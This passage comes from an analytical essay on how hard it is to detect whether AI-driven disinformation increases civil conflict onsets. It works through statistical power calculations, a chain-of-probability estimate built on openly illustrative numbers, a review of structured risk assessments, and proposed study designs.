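T = 7.84(2 + r) / (λr²)

The table shows the number of years needed in each period.

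| Onsets a year before the rise | 10% rise | 25% rise | 50% rise | Doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 (civil wars, from Fearon and Laitin) | 716 | 123 | 34 | 10 |
| 4 (new conflicts only) | 412 | 71 | 20 | 6 |
| 5 (between the two counts) | 329 | 56 | 16 | 5 |
| 6 (new conflicts and restarts) | 274 | 47 | 13 | 4 |

UCDP's records now cover three full years since ChatGPT's release, 2023 to 2025. At four onsets a year, a comparison with the previous three years could reliably detect only a rise of about 150% or more, from 12 onsets to at least 30. The formula is rough for counts this small, but the data are unlikely to show a 20% or even a 50% effect yet.

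A longer record from before AI would help, but even knowing the earlier rate exactly would only cut the number of years needed after the change by about half. At five onsets a year, researchers would still need roughly 160 years to detect a 10% rise and seven to detect a 50% rise. The earlier rate is also hard to pin down because it has shifted since 1946 for reasons such as the end of the colonial empires and the spread of Islamic State.

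The assumption that conflict onsets are independent is too generous. A single organisation, such as Islamic State, can start conflicts in several countries within a few years, so onsets cluster and the annual count varies more than a Poisson distribution allows. If the variance of the annual count were twice its mean, every figure in the table would double.

The assumption that nothing else changes is even less realistic. Suppose that in 2040 researchers find 50% more onsets than before 2023. Cheap drones, rivalry between great powers and cuts in foreign aid could all explain the increase, and researchers could not separate their effects from AI's using the count alone.

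Research on wars between states has run into the same difficulty. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, asked whether such wars became rarer after the Second World War. Those with at least 26,625 battle deaths began about every 2.7 years from 1914 to 1939 but only about every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. But when Clauset simulated many histories in which the risk never changed, most of them included a period at least as long and as peaceful. The calm would have to last about another century before anyone could confidently distinguish it from chance. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) similarly found no trend in the number of armed conflicts.

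Clauset ruled out a dramatic change in the risk, but not a smaller one. If the number of civil conflicts stays flat over the next decade, that would support a similarly limited conclusion about AI.

### What a small rise would mean

An effect can be too small to detect and still do great harm. At five onsets a year, a 10% rise means one additional conflict every two years. Researchers would need 329 years of data after the change to detect it, and by then about 165 additional conflicts would have begun.

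The same rise is easy to miss in a single country. A 10% increase in a 1% annual risk means one extra onset per 1,000 country-years. In a stable rich country with an annual risk of about 0.1%, the same increase means one per 10,000. AI would have to multiply that country's risk tenfold to bring it to 1%.

Walter puts the risk of civil conflict at 4% a year for countries with both of her warning signs. In such a fragile country, a 10% rise would raise the annual risk to 4.4% and the risk over a decade from about 34% to 36%. People living there would not notice the difference, but across 40 such countries it would add about one conflict every six years, compared with one every 250 years across 40 stable rich countries.

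### An estimate along the chain

Researchers can try to estimate the effect from the steps that lead from a message to a war, instead of waiting for more conflicts to begin. Every number in the following table is an assumption, chosen only to show how such an estimate behaves. Each number after the first is the probability of a step, given that the earlier steps have happened. The last column shows how the result changes when one number varies across its range and the others stay at their central values.

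| Step | Central value | Range | Extra onsets per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted campaigns aimed at fragile countries each year | 200 | 100–400 | 1.8–7.2 |
| The campaign reaches people in a place close to violence | 10% | 3–30% | 1.1–10.8 |
| Enough of them believe it, or expect others to act on it | 30% | 15–60% | 1.8–7.2 |
| Some of them attack | 10% | 3–30% | 1.1–10.8 |
| An armed group forms, or a dormant one returns to fighting | 6% | 1–50% | 0.6–30 |
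| The state fails to stop the fighting before 25 people die | 50% | 25–75% | 1.8–5.4 |
| None of this would have happened without AI | 20% | 5–80% | 0.9–14.4 |

Multiplying the central values gives 0.0036 extra onsets a year, or about one every 280 years. That is a rise of less than 0.1% compared with five onsets a year.

Doubling any of the numbers doubles the result, so the step with the widest range affects it most. That step is the formation or return of an armed group. Its range is wide because rioters rarely form a rebel army, but former rebels who still have their rifles and commanders might need only one more reason to fight.

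This difference can be lost in an average. The risk could average 6% because one campaign in ten reaches a place where a dormant group has an even chance of returning to war, while the chance everywhere else is 1%. About 85% of the risk would come from those few campaigns. Knowing where those groups are would improve the estimate more than another measurement of how many points a chatbot moves opinions.

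AI's own contribution has the second widest range. It would be close to zero for a rumour like the one after the Southport murders, which anyone could have invented, but it might be high for a cloned voice that gives a militia a false order, since few propagandists could have faked that convincingly by other means. Campaigns aimed at the same people compete for their attention, so twice as many campaigns would probably add less than twice the risk.

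The estimates range from one extra onset in about 600,000 years, if every number is at the bottom of its range, to more than six a year, if every number is at the top. The highest estimate is difficult to reconcile with UCDP's figures. It implies about 19 additional conflicts from 2023 to 2025, when the number of conflicts within states hardly rose. For both to be true, nearly as many other conflicts would have had to end, or the campaigns would have had to start late in the period. The figures can't rule out any estimate much lower than this.

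The calculation also leaves out some routes to war. A forged document could start one by misleading three commanders, without reaching a crowd, and a campaign that splits an army could weaken the state everywhere at once. AI may prevent some conflicts too, for instance by translating warnings or helping a radio station check a rumour before broadcasting it. The net effect could therefore be larger than calculated, or even negative.

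### Structured risk assessments

Some researchers assess risks like this one in words instead of invented numbers. The most relevant recent example is Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang's *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which covers every conflict other than a war between great powers, including civil wars and proxy wars. They mainly examine whether, as AI improves, such conflicts could lead to war between great powers, catastrophic terrorism or loss of human control over AI. They do not set out to explain how AI might start a civil war.

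For war between great powers, they multiply four rates: how often smaller conflicts occur, how often great powers join them on opposing sides, how often this creates pressure to escalate, and how often attempts to calm the crisis fail. They then judge from published research and historical cases how AI might change each rate. They describe their confidence using British intelligence analysts' scale, on which terms such as "highly likely" correspond to ranges of probability.

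Kempkey and colleagues warn that when they call an increase highly likely, they mean that a rate will probably rise, not that it will rise much. An increase from 1% to 1.1% and one from 1% to 10% would both fit, so nobody can calculate a number of additional wars from their ratings. Their conclusions also depend on smaller states and armed groups getting access to sufficiently capable AI, and they do not forecast when that will happen.

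The paper discusses disinformation mostly as something that makes existing conflicts more dangerous. For example, fake images and reports from a civil war could make it harder for great powers to know what is happening or to trust each other's messages in a crisis. The paper lists information quality among five factors that recur across its scenarios and deserve the most research. It doesn't model how the scenarios interact, and notes that this could lead it to underestimate the total risk or count some of it twice.

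One of their scenarios bears on the most uncertain step in the chain. They suggest that AI could help armed groups coordinate without the decades of training, funding and personal ties that such networks have needed. If so, AI would make armed groups easier to build, which propaganda alone can't do. But they have less confidence in this scenario than in their others about terrorism, because there is no precedent for AI enabling a kind of coordination that groups couldn't achieve before.

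The better-known warnings are also hard to turn into a probability that AI will start a civil war. The World Economic Forum's respondents ranked misinformation by severity but did not estimate how often it leads to war. Walter's 4% covers every cause of civil war, and her book appeared before ChatGPT. A forecaster could fill this gap by estimating the chance of civil conflict in a named country and period, first if AI-driven operations continue and then if they stop. The difference would be the claimed effect, which readers could compare with the country's base rate.

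### Studies that could find smaller effects

Researchers can study individual violent events as well as whole wars. UCDP also records individual deadly events, which it can often trace to a specific village and day, according to Our World in Data. ACLED (2025), which tracks political violence and protest, recorded more than 205,400 violent events in the year to mid-November 2025, or tens of thousands for every new civil conflict.

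The gain in sensitivity could be large. Suppose that AI-driven operations targeted half of the 10,674 African squares in Pierskalla and Hollenbach's study, and that 3.3% of the other half had deadly violence each year, which was the study's overall rate. By the same standards as before, detecting a 10% rise would take about nine years of data, and detecting a 50% rise would take less than one. But violence spreads between neighbouring squares, so detection would take longer. If violence always rose and fell together in blocks of ten squares, detecting the 10% rise would take about ninety years. Like the phone and radio studies, this one couldn't isolate the onset of conflict or detect an effect on the country as a whole.

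It is harder to find places that differ in their exposure to AI-driven operations for reasons unrelated to violence. The date when models can write or speak the local language well is a more promising measure of exposure than the date when chatbots become available in the country, because a propagandist can use a chatbot from anywhere. Researchers could test new models in dozens of African languages, then compare districts before and after AI became fluent in the language spoken there, much as Fergusson and Molina did with Facebook. Because fluent AI would also improve the reporting of attacks, they would need a record of violence that doesn't depend on the news, such as hospital admissions.

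Researchers could also compare violence before and after an AI company bans a propagandist's accounts, since the propagandist loses the company's tools on a date they did not choose. If the operation's content had been causing violence, attacks in the places it targeted should fall after the ban, compared with places targeted by operations the company had not yet found. AI companies would have to give researchers the dates, languages and target areas of all the operations they stop, including those they don't publicise. The method would fail if operators quickly switched to another model, or if companies tended to act just after violence had drawn their attention to an operation.

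Researchers could also study outages at AI companies, as Müller and Schwarz did with Facebook's, but this would probably be less informative. An afternoon's outage would hardly affect an operator who has queued up a month of videos, as the one in Bangladesh did, and it wouldn't affect one who runs a model on his own computers. It might disrupt accounts that hold live conversations, because their replies would stop within minutes.

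A forecast registered in advance would prevent people from blaming AI only after a war has started. Each January, researchers could publish two probabilities of conflict for every fragile country, one from an ordinary forecasting model and one from the same model with a measure of AI-driven operations added. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes a forecasting competition that provides a precedent.

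Comparing the two models on conflict onsets would also take a long time. Suppose the ordinary model gives each of 40 countries a 2% annual risk, the other model gives them 3%, and 3% is correct. On average, it would take about 34 years for the record of wars to become 20 times as probable under the 3% model as under the 2% model. Researchers would get an answer much sooner by forecasting violence by district and month, especially if they also named in advance the places where they expected AI to make no difference.
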